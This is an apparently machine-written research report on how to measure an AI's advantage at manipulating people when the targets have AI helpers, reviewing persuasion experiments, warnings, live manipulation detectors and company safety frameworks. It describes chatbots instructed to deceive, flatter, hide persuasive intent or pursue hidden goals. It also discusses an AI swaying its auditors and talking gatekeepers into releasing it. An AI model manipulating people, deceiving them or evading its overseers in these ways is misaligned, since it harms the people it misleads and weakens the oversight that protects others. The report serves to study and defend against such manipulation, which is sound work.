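# Measuring an AI's power to manipulate when its targets also have AI help

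## What it means to compare an AI's manipulation with a human baseline

An AI system manipulates people when it changes what they believe or do by misleading them or exploiting their weaknesses, instead of giving them good reasons. Much of the research on this subject, and most of the warnings about it, describe AI as better than humans at changing minds, or even "superhuman". The baseline for this comparison is the people the AI is compared with, using whatever tools they have. Some of those people now have AI tools, which makes the baseline harder to choose.

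Suppose two people plan a trip with the same chatbot, which gives mostly useful replies but sometimes flatters them or pushes one brand over its competitors. One has no help spotting this. The other has a separate program in his browser that reads each reply as it arrives and alerts him when one looks manipulative. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment with 150 people, who each planned a trip and researched a presentation for work. The researchers chose the manipulative moves beforehand and had the chatbot work them into otherwise ordinary conversations, with an animated dog delivering the warnings. Participants without this help followed the chatbot's steered recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who got a simple alert at the moment of the manipulative reply.

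The chatbot used the same manipulative script with both groups, but someone who wanted a single figure for its power to manipulate would have to choose between two, one for unaided targets and one for assisted targets. A target is a person the AI is trying to influence, and an unaided target has no AI help while it happens. Unaided targets may still have friends, their own memory and an ability to recognize sales tactics.

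### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any change in what someone believes or does that comes about through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair, and manipulation is persuasion by unfair means. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates persuasion from coercion because persuasion works through a person's own thinking, in a way the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion uses open argument that the target can inspect, while manipulation covertly exploits weak points in how the target makes decisions. Deception is manipulation that plants false beliefs. The review also gives a rough test from earlier writers on autonomy. People who have changed their minds for good reasons can see how it happened and stand by the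 result, while people who find out they were manipulated feel "played". This report defines manipulation a little more broadly than the review does, because it does not require secrecy. A message that openly stirs up panic in a frightened person also counts.

Most experiments measure persuasion rather than manipulation, partly because persuasion is easier to measure. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had them chat with a human or an AI persuader, and asked again. They then compared the change with the change in people who had chatted about something non-political. This procedure clearly measures how far opinion moved, but not how the persuader moved it. To call one of these conversations manipulative, a researcher would have to read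 the messages, check which claims were true, and judge whether the target could tell what the persuader was trying to do.

Jones and Bergen point out that a person or an AI instructed to change somebody's mind will probably mix honest and manipulative tactics, and that there may be no clear line between the two. Their example is the selective use of facts. A persuader who mentions only the evidence on one side can write a message that gives a false impression even though every sentence is true.

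Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beat expert humans is therefore about persuasion. They had prompted the AI to persuade by providing information, and they attribute much of its advantage to how much information it could deliver quickly. Winning this way doesn't show whether an AI would be good or bad at manipulation. Some experiments get closer to testing that. The chatbot in *AI Watchdog* had manipulative moves written into its script. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of chatbots that promote sponsored products, the researchers told the model in one condition to hide its persuasive intent, and only 9.5% of participants detected it, which an attitude scale could not have shown.

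The distinction also matters for defenses. An AI helper that made people impossible to persuade would get a perfect score on an attitude scale, even though it would stop them from learning from other people.

### Which humans the AI is better than

"Better than humans" can refer to humans in different roles. In most headlines, the human is a rival persuader, someone who tries to persuade the same kind of target and whose success is compared with the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with randomly chosen online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI shifted opinion more than any of these groups did. This is the right comparison when persuaders compete for an audience, as in an election, or in fundraising, where donors choose among causes.

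A rival can have AI help too. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap narrowed but did not close. This help was limited, since the debaters still wrote their own messages once the contest began. A rival who could consult a chatbot between replies would be a different opponent, and if the rival pasted in the chatbot's answers, the comparison would be between two AIs.

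The target's risk depends on how far the AI can move them and how much they can resist, not on whether the AI outperforms a human persuader. An AI might be no better than a decent human salesman and still talk a tired, lonely customer into something foolish. Targets can get help from warnings, detectors, advisors that check claims or argue the other side, or filters that decide what reaches them. Even slight help can matter. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), short warnings reduced how much an AI changed people's attitudes and beliefs.

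A responder is a person or institution that answers, exposes or blocks an influence attempt aimed at others. Responders include journalists, election officials, rival campaigns and the staff who remove fake accounts from social networks. Laboratory experiments tend to leave them out. In the first debate experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and participants gave their second rating straight afterwards, so no third party had a chance to reply. Outside the laboratory, responders may rebut a false story the day after it convinces a thousand voters. AI can help them find such stories sooner and draft rebuttals faster, even when the voters have no AI of their own.

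One person can occupy two of these positions. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the worry that an AI with bad objectives might try to sway its auditors. Such an auditor is both the AI's target and a responder on behalf of everyone who relies on her report. If the AI wins her over, it removes a defense that protected many other people.

An AI that persuades unaided people better than the best humans do may not keep that lead when its targets have AI help. As an illustration, suppose an AI moves unaided people by 12 points on a 100-point scale and the best human persuader moves them by 8. If every target gets an advisor that halves both effects, the AI still leads, 6 to 4, though it now moves people less than the human did when they were unaided. But if the advisor mainly catches invented facts, and the AI relied on them more than the human did, the AI's effect might fall to 3 and the human's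 only to 7, reversing the ranking. An experiment in which every target is unaided cannot distinguish between these two cases, however skilled its human persuaders are.

### Bostrom's "superpower"

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential version of the claim that an AI could gain power through manipulation. He lists six strategically important tasks (intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity) and calls a sufficiently great ability in any of them a "superpower". Social manipulation, in his list, includes modelling people's psychology, manipulating them and persuading them through rhetoric. An AI with this superpower could recruit human supporters, talk its gatekeepers into letting it out of a sealed computer, or persuade states and organizations to adopt a course of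 action.

These uses involve different humans. The gatekeeper is a target who may be alone at a keyboard. A government that an AI is trying to persuade has advisers, opponents who lobby it and a press that watches it, so that case also involves rivals and responders.

*Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, counts an ability at any of the six tasks as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. In chapter 6 of the book, Bostrom gives a different standard for strategizing, social manipulation and hacking. For these he asks only that the AI be very skilled relative to the others involved, who include computer security experts, rival strategists and the people it is trying to influence. He applies the combined-capabilities standard only to intelligence amplification, technology research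 and economic productivity, although he presents it as continuing the same idea of comparing the AI's skill with that of others.

For social manipulation, Bostrom's stricter standard probably doesn't take account of defenders. Read literally, it compares the AI's skill at manipulating people with everyone else's skill at manipulating people, which is the rival comparison on the scale of a civilization. His looser sentence does include defenders, since influence targets resist manipulation and security experts stop hackers. He does not say whether targets have their tools, but hackers never face a security expert without software, and it would be odd to take away the target's advisor while leaving the expert her firewall.

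Bostrom also infers from his definition that at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. If unaided humans were the baseline, two AIs could both far exceed them and both would qualify, so the comparison has to include other AIs. In a note, he allows an extended sense in which two AIs might each have the superpower, relative to a field that includes all of human civilization "but excludes the other AI". A test on unaided people makes the same exclusion. Bostrom treats this as a special usage, and his ordinary sense is already closer to a world in which defenders have AI.

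A superpower concerns one kind of task. Bostrom's broader notion is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough to achieve complete world domination. As a loose analogy, he discusses the years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, but even that case is disputed. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for the same reading group, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities while its monopoly lasted. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. An AI that can change the minds of most people it talks to has a remarkable ability, but whether that ability could add up to world domination depends on many other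 things, including what everyone else does in the meantime.

### Unaided people or assisted people

There are two main candidates for the baseline, and each has a good reason behind it.

One reason to test an AI on unaided people is to isolate its own ability to manipulate. If a new model moves assisted targets less than an older model did, the new model may be a weaker persuader, or the helper may have improved since the last test. Testing without the helper removes this ambiguity, so developers can compare one model with the next. People also face chatbots unaided outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their dog because users have so little support for recognizing and resisting manipulation. The unaided figure is the relevant one for someone talking to a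 manipulative chatbot without a helper.

The case for comparing an AI with assisted people is that its power depends on the opposition it actually meets. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this point in the discussion under Grace's post. He thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because that world was completely unprepared, but he would have been surprised if this were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Another commenter objected to an example in which an AI competes with a human at financial trading, because he thought the realistic opponent was a human teamed up with a narrow AI.

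A third participant replied to him with the example of a chess match in which a grandmaster, Daniel Naroditsky, and an older chess program, Rybka, played together against a stronger program, Stockfish 5, and lost by 3.5 to 0.5. Chess is not persuasion, but the match shows that there is no single assisted baseline, so a claim about assisted people has to specify the assistance. The result depends on how good the helper is compared with the attacker, and also on how the help arrives. Of the four versions of the dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried, only one significantly reduced compliance.

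A person with a bad advisor may be easier to mislead than a person with none, so the figure for unaided people can't be treated as an upper limit either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an evaluation of live monitoring tools in which faulty monitors steered users away from accurate content.

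## How manipulation advantage is measured, and what tests on unaided people show

Most of what researchers know about AI's advantage over human persuaders comes from one experimental design, in which the targets have no AI help.

### The standard experiment

Each target first rates an opinion. Software then randomly assigns the target to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group that chats about something neutral, and the target rates the same opinion again afterward. Because the groups start out alike on average, a later difference between them most likely comes from the conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert humans, each rating is the average of three questions, which makes it steadier than a single answer. Conversations lasted two to ten exchanges, and targets could leave after the second. The human persuaders were logged in and waiting, and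 nobody told the targets whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

People's answers drift even when nobody is persuading them. Someone who marks 62 may mark 58 a quarter of an hour later out of carelessness, or because the first question set them thinking. The control group drifts too, so the researchers can subtract the drift:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

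Hackenburg and colleagues estimate this with a regression that adjusts for each target's starting attitude, the issue, and the number of conversations the target had already had. It also allows for some persuaders and targets being unusual. An effect of 8 points means that people who faced persuasion finished 8 points closer to the persuader's side than similar people who talked about something else.

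### AI against trained and motivated humans

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four of these experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human opponents. The first was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed to change people's minds in a three-week tournament. The second was debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers let them vote on which issues to debate and paid them to do research. The third was canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best persuaders in every group except the random workers could win up to £1,000.

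| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About 16 paid hours, plus coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

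The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best human, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, against an AI average of 13.9. Among targets who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% ended up in favor after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. The AI's lead over humans was smaller among targets who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), so a target's own knowledge makes some difference even without AI help.

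The coaching tool showed the debaters their old transcripts, marked with how far each conversation had moved the target. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on targets rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI's results from the same round by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. Only the debaters received this help, and their targets had no tool, so the result doesn't show whether an audience with AI help could resist the debaters or the AI.

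Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. Normally it answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds and limited it to about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

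So the AI's lead seems to come mostly from making more claims, although the experiment doesn't show why this works. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. A long list might also look like a strong case simply because it is long.

Volume is a problem for unaided targets because they were very bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the target felt that the persuader had lied. A helper might do better, since software can read 294 words as quickly as an AI writes them. The result for the slowed-down AI also suggests that a tool on the target's side might remove much of the lead by shortening or delaying messages. The study didn't test this, and it might not work as well as the constraint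 did, because a summary that kept the twelve best of 37 claims could be more persuasive than a message from an AI that only had room for twelve.

In the fourth experiment, which measured behavior, targets talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers about the charity Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give away. The canvassers' company had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so the charity was familiar to them. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Both amounts are small, and people may guard their savings more carefully than a bonus they have just received.

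In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the targets again. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes a second time, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers. The effect of one conversation with a stranger mostly wears off, so an AI would probably have to keep talking to people to have a lasting influence on them. Repeated conversations would also give people more chances to notice something wrong, while a single 14-minute conversation gives them very few.

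### When the persuader is lying

An attitude scale has no right answer, so it can't show whether a target has been led toward the truth or away from it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer systems have long since surpassed.

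Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues caution that there was less room to raise people's accuracy than to lower it, which may explain part of this difference.

The quiz also shows why a compliance rate needs a control group: some people would have answered wrongly without being deceived. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people gave that answer 45.7% of the time, but people taking the quiz alone were already wrong 29.8% of the time. Claude's lies reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 55.1%, or about 15 points, while human liars reduced it by about 8 points. Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by about 12 points.

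The researchers barred these quiz takers from using web search or generative AI tools and said they would exclude anyone who did. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate the persuader's skill, but trivia answers are very easy to look up. With a search engine, people would probably have got more answers right on their own, and lying confidently about a checkable fact would have been much riskier for the persuader.

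Even without tools, quiz takers learned to resist Claude better as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question, almost entirely on questions where it was lying. Once a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall in this way. In a follow-up experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders from the first experiment only when it was lying, and its lead faded in the same way. Unaided people can therefore defend themselves to some extent, and a persuader's advantage in the first few minutes may overstate its advantage over a longer relationship.

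A fact-checker can only catch false claims, so its value as a defense depends on how much a persuader relies on them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They used an AI fact-checker to rate the accuracy of the models' 466,769 claims, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

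One method was to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would change the target's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. On open-source models this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

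A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Telling the newer version to focus on facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. That strategy was the most persuasive of eight overall. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique people worry about most, increased persuasiveness by less than one point.

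Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some evidence that the models did not persuade people by lying to them. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. False claims seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims so fast.

If so, deleting the false claims might not help much. The researchers estimate that a persuader with the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points while making about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. Across the different strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so deleting the false ones would remove roughly 2 of the 15.9 points. This estimate is crude because it treats a correlation between strategies as the effect of a single claim. It also leaves out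 trust. In the quiz, people who had seen through one of Claude's lies became less willing to believe it about anything, so a fact-checker that tells people they have been misled may help far more than one that silently deletes the errors.

### Counting manipulation separately from its success

The experiments so far measure how much a persuader influenced people, by any means. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind also counted the manipulative moves in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who had to form a view about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

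The model had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to favor the riskier of two funds. In one condition, it was also told to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, it was given no techniques and told not to deceive anyone. A control group had no conversation and instead turned over cards with short arguments on them. Afterwards, people could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

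The researchers call the frequency of manipulative moves the model's *propensity*. In the policy conversations, a second AI checked each reply for eight of these moves, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the model to manipulate and in 8.8% when they hadn't. *Efficacy* is how often people changed their beliefs or behavior. The researchers call this persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy, because a person in a manipulative conversation may have been convinced by a good argument.

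In the policy conversations, telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative replies (propensity), but the model changed people's minds about equally often with or without that instruction (efficacy). Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in its favor, while those in which it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when it was already losing. In finance and health, the model did better on some measures of belief when told to manipulate.

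This is a problem for any defense that works by spotting manipulative language. Such a defense addresses propensity, and if the language isn't what changes people's minds, a program could flag every guilt trip and the measured effect on people's views would stay about the same. The defense would still have some value to people who don't want an AI to treat them that way.

The control condition affects the results too. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with small talk, whereas the Google DeepMind study compared its model with cards that made a short, one-sided case for the same conclusion. The two studies' headline results therefore aren't directly comparable. On health, the version of the model that wasn't told to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned toward, perhaps partly because the cards looked like reviews from other users, which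 people tend to trust.

As in the quiz, participants in the policy study couldn't get help. The researchers had invented the charities, so they barred people from leaving the browser window to look them up, much as a scammer keeps a victim on the phone. A target with AI help could have found out in seconds that the charities didn't exist.

### Manipulation in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", a level of ability that calls for extra precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company defined it as the ability of a model, if misused, to "systematically and substantially change beliefs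 and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) called this level "exploratory" in a post accompanying its manipulation study. The level is still in version 3.1, which the company published on April 17, 2026, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In that version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

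The 2025 definition sets no baseline for a "substantial" change, which could be measured against a human persuader, an older model or no persuasion at all. It also leaves open whether the people in those high-stakes contexts have any help. In practice, the company's tests supply some of these missing details. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3, and their baseline is an unaided person reading cards.

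OpenAI has changed its approach more than once. An early version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), and Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", because the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe, but he found this unconvincing. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does have a risk tier for harmful manipulation, alongside tiers for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control.

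In its 2025 explanation, OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society. It pointed to its work on labeling where digital content comes from, and to state laws on the same subject. This claim concerns responders and tools that targets might use, and it could well be right. But if a company relies on such defenses when it decides how dangerous a persuasive model is, it needs some idea of how much they protect people, which experiments on unaided targets can't measure.

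### Crossing the persuader with the target

The experiment that could supply it would have targets talk to either a human or an AI persuader, and would give a random half of each group an AI helper. This would produce four combinations of persuader and target.

A study that gives some people an AI helper would need two control groups, because the helper can change opinions without any persuader present. For example, someone whose helper explains housing policy may change her mind about rent control even if her only other conversation was about gardening. The effect of persuasion on assisted people is therefore the difference between assisted people who met a persuader and assisted people who didn't. The study should also count everyone who was offered the helper, including people who ignored it, because the helper can't protect people who don't use it.

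From these effects one can calculate the protection rate, which is the share of the influence that the defense removes:

protection rate = 1 − (effect on assisted targets ÷ effect on unaided targets)

Suppose an AI moves unaided people by 13 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found, and moves people who have an advisor by 5.2 points. Dividing 5.2 by 13 gives 0.4, so the protection rate is 1 − 0.4, or 60%. A rate of zero means the advisor made no difference, and a negative rate means it made people easier to move.

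The denominator of the protection rate must be the effect of the steering, which is compliance among steered people minus compliance in a control group. In the trip-planning experiment with the animated dog, an alert cut compliance with the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. If nobody would have chosen those options without the steering, the protection rate is about 25%. If 40% would have chosen them anyway, the steering added 31.7 points without the alert and 13.7 with it, so the protection rate is 57%.

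A single protection rate also doesn't show whether the helper blocked true or false persuasion. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, a helper that completely cancelled Claude's influence would have a protection rate of 100%. It would have raised people's accuracy by about 15 points on the questions where Claude lied and lowered it by about 12 on the questions where Claude was right. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would have risen by 1.5 points, compared with about 7.5 for a helper that blocked only the lies. So the experiment should have the persuader argue for true conclusions as well as false ones, and report a protection rate for each.

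The design needs one more arm, in which the persuader adapts to the defense. A helper that works well against an AI that has never faced it may do badly once the AI has practiced. The coaching round in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good model, with the AI coached instead of the debaters. Researchers could show the AI transcripts of its failures against assisted targets and let it try again. Or they could train a reward model on conversations with assisted people and use it to pick the replies most likely to persuade them despite the helper. The human persuaders should have the same chance to practice, or the comparison would favor the AI.

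The table continues the example with invented numbers.

| Persuader | Effect on unaided targets | Effect on assisted targets | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| AI, new to the helper | 13 | 5.2 | 60% |
| AI, after practice against the helper | 13 | 9.1 | 30% |

In the second row, where the AI has not yet practised, assisted people are safer from it than from a human. A researcher who stopped there would miss that the AI leads again by about 3 points after practice. That lead is smaller than the 5 points it had over the human when nobody had help, and people with helpers are still better off than they were without them.

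No published study appears to fill all of these cells. Hackenburg and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders, but only on unaided targets. Experiments on warnings compared people with and without protection, but only against AI persuaders, and their results conflict. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points, while in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, a similar disclosure made no detectable difference. No study seems to have tested a human persuader against an assisted target. Without that test, nobody can tell whether AI helpers protect people from AI in particular or from persuasion in general.

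Filling the gaps with numbers from separate studies would be risky. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, the AI moved people who had received no warning by an average of 8.4 points, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 16.3. Dividing by such an uncertain number can produce almost any protection rate. Studies also differ in their issues, models and countries, and Akbulut and colleagues found that results from India mostly did not match those from Britain or the United States.

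A single experiment that tested every condition would have to be large. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 1,000 conversations for each group of humans, which measured the AI's lead over each group to within about 1.5 points. To find out whether a helper shrinks that lead, researchers would have to measure it with and without the helper, and the difference between the two measurements would be uncertain by about 2.1 points. A study with twice as many conversations might well miss the effect of a helper that cut the AI's lead over elite debaters from 4.6 points to 3.

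## Warnings and manipulation detectors

Two simple defenses leave the chatbot's messages unchanged and change only what the user knows about them. The first is a general warning that chatbots can try to persuade people, given to every user in the same words before the conversation. The second is a detector, an AI that monitors the conversation as it happens. After each exchange, it reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, sorts the reply into a category such as "flattery" or "nothing wrong", and alerts the user if the category suggests manipulation.

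A general warning about manipulation takes almost no resources to provide, and it can't be wrong about a particular message because it doesn't refer to one. A detector can draw attention to the specific reply that is manipulative, but only if it identifies that reply correctly.

### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Reed Orchinik and David Rand, September 2026, not yet peer reviewed) reports the largest test of general warnings, two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their political views before and after at least three exchanges with a chatbot that was trying to change those views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

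In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. People can probably work out which side a chatbot is on after a reply or two.

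Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% across both experiments (margin of error 36.8% to 59.5%). Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.42 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. A 48.1% reduction would leave a shift of about 4.4 points.

That calculation is only an illustration because, as Orchinik and Rand point out, the 8.42 points may include change that the chatbot did not cause. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, except when that view was near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway. The experiments had no neutral control group to measure this drift. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, since both groups would drift, but the protection rate would change. If 2 of the points were drift, the chatbot would have moved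 unwarned people by 6.4 points and warned people by 2.4, and the protection rate would be about 63%.

The method of averaging matters too, and here the correction goes the other way. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each issue and then pooled the percentages. When they pooled the raw points instead, the warning reduced attitude change by 2.06 points, only about a quarter of 8.42. The two methods weight the issues differently, so the quarter isn't a proper estimate either. Still, a warning probably reduces attitude change by two or three points rather than four.

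The warning did not make people much more suspicious of AI in general. Their trust in generative AI was 0.83 points out of 100 lower than that of people who saw no warning. This difference could be chance, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 2.4 points. The result is encouraging, because a defense that scared people away from useful chatbots would have a serious drawback. But people can keep trusting AI in general and still become less willing to accept a good argument from it. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade people on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the results can't show whether warned people would also resist an accurate correction.

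Some warned people may also have changed their minds but not wanted to admit it, because they had just read that chatbots can manipulate people. The first experiment guarded against this a little by asking people to choose which of two housing charities should receive $100, but this was only one of the five answers that made up the score.

Preparation can also be more elaborate than a paragraph. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants role-played a language model going through training, and persuasion then succeeded less often across three scenarios combined. In the scenario that the researchers considered ethical, a hotel recommendation, those who had done the exercise rated the persuasion as more truthful and socially responsible than those who hadn't. So learning how language models work may not simply make people suspicious of everything the models produce.

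### An alert during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance preparation with live alerts in their August 2026 experiment with the animated dog. They had GPT-4o use five kinds of manipulation: flattering the user, favoring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user hadn't raised, and encouraging something harmful. While planning a trip to Paris, for example, it described one hotel in two or three warm sentences and a nearby competitor in one flat sentence. Both hotels were real, and the one it favored cost more and had worse Google ratings.

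The researchers put 30 people in each of five groups. A separate model, Llama 3.3, read every exchange in the background, but only two of the groups saw its alerts. Each alert named the suspected kind of manipulation and included a question about the reply but no advice on what the user should do.

| Help | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five kinds of manipulation | 60.0% |
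| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message as practice | 59.3% |
| Immediate alert that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate alert that the user had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. The briefings may also have helped, since their results came fairly close to significance and an experiment with 30 people per group can easily miss a modest effect. The difference between the two kinds of alert could be due to chance.

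Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the compulsory reply to work best, because making people stop and think had reduced their overreliance on AI in earlier studies of one-off decisions. They guess that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

The alert's effect was clearest in the choice of hotel. Half of the people without help picked the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the alert they could dismiss. The ratings were online, and an alert just before the choice gave people a reason to check them. But the choices were hypothetical, and people spending their own money might have checked the ratings without an alert.

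### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Participants could click a flag on any message they thought was manipulative. Eighty percent never flagged a manipulative message. The dismissible alert changed people's choices, but those who got it flagged an average of 4.3% of the manipulative messages, about the same as the 3.7% for people without help. They also did not rate the conversations as more manipulative when the researchers asked them afterwards.

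The flags may understate what people noticed, since someone who has just seen a dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it as well. But this can't explain the later ratings, and other results also showed that noticing more manipulation didn't always mean resisting it more. Across all the groups, people were most likely to flag messages in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories (14.0%), yet they followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with those messages. People who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but followed just as many of the steered recommendations.

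Travelers can notice manipulation without resisting it, because noticing is a judgment about the chatbot and resisting is a decision about a hotel or a restaurant. One traveler may realize that a chatbot can't remember the smell of a Paris bakery and go there anyway, because she likes bread and has no other bakery in mind. Another may resist without really noticing, if she sees an alert, compares two hotels' ratings and picks the better one without forming any opinion about the chatbot's motives.

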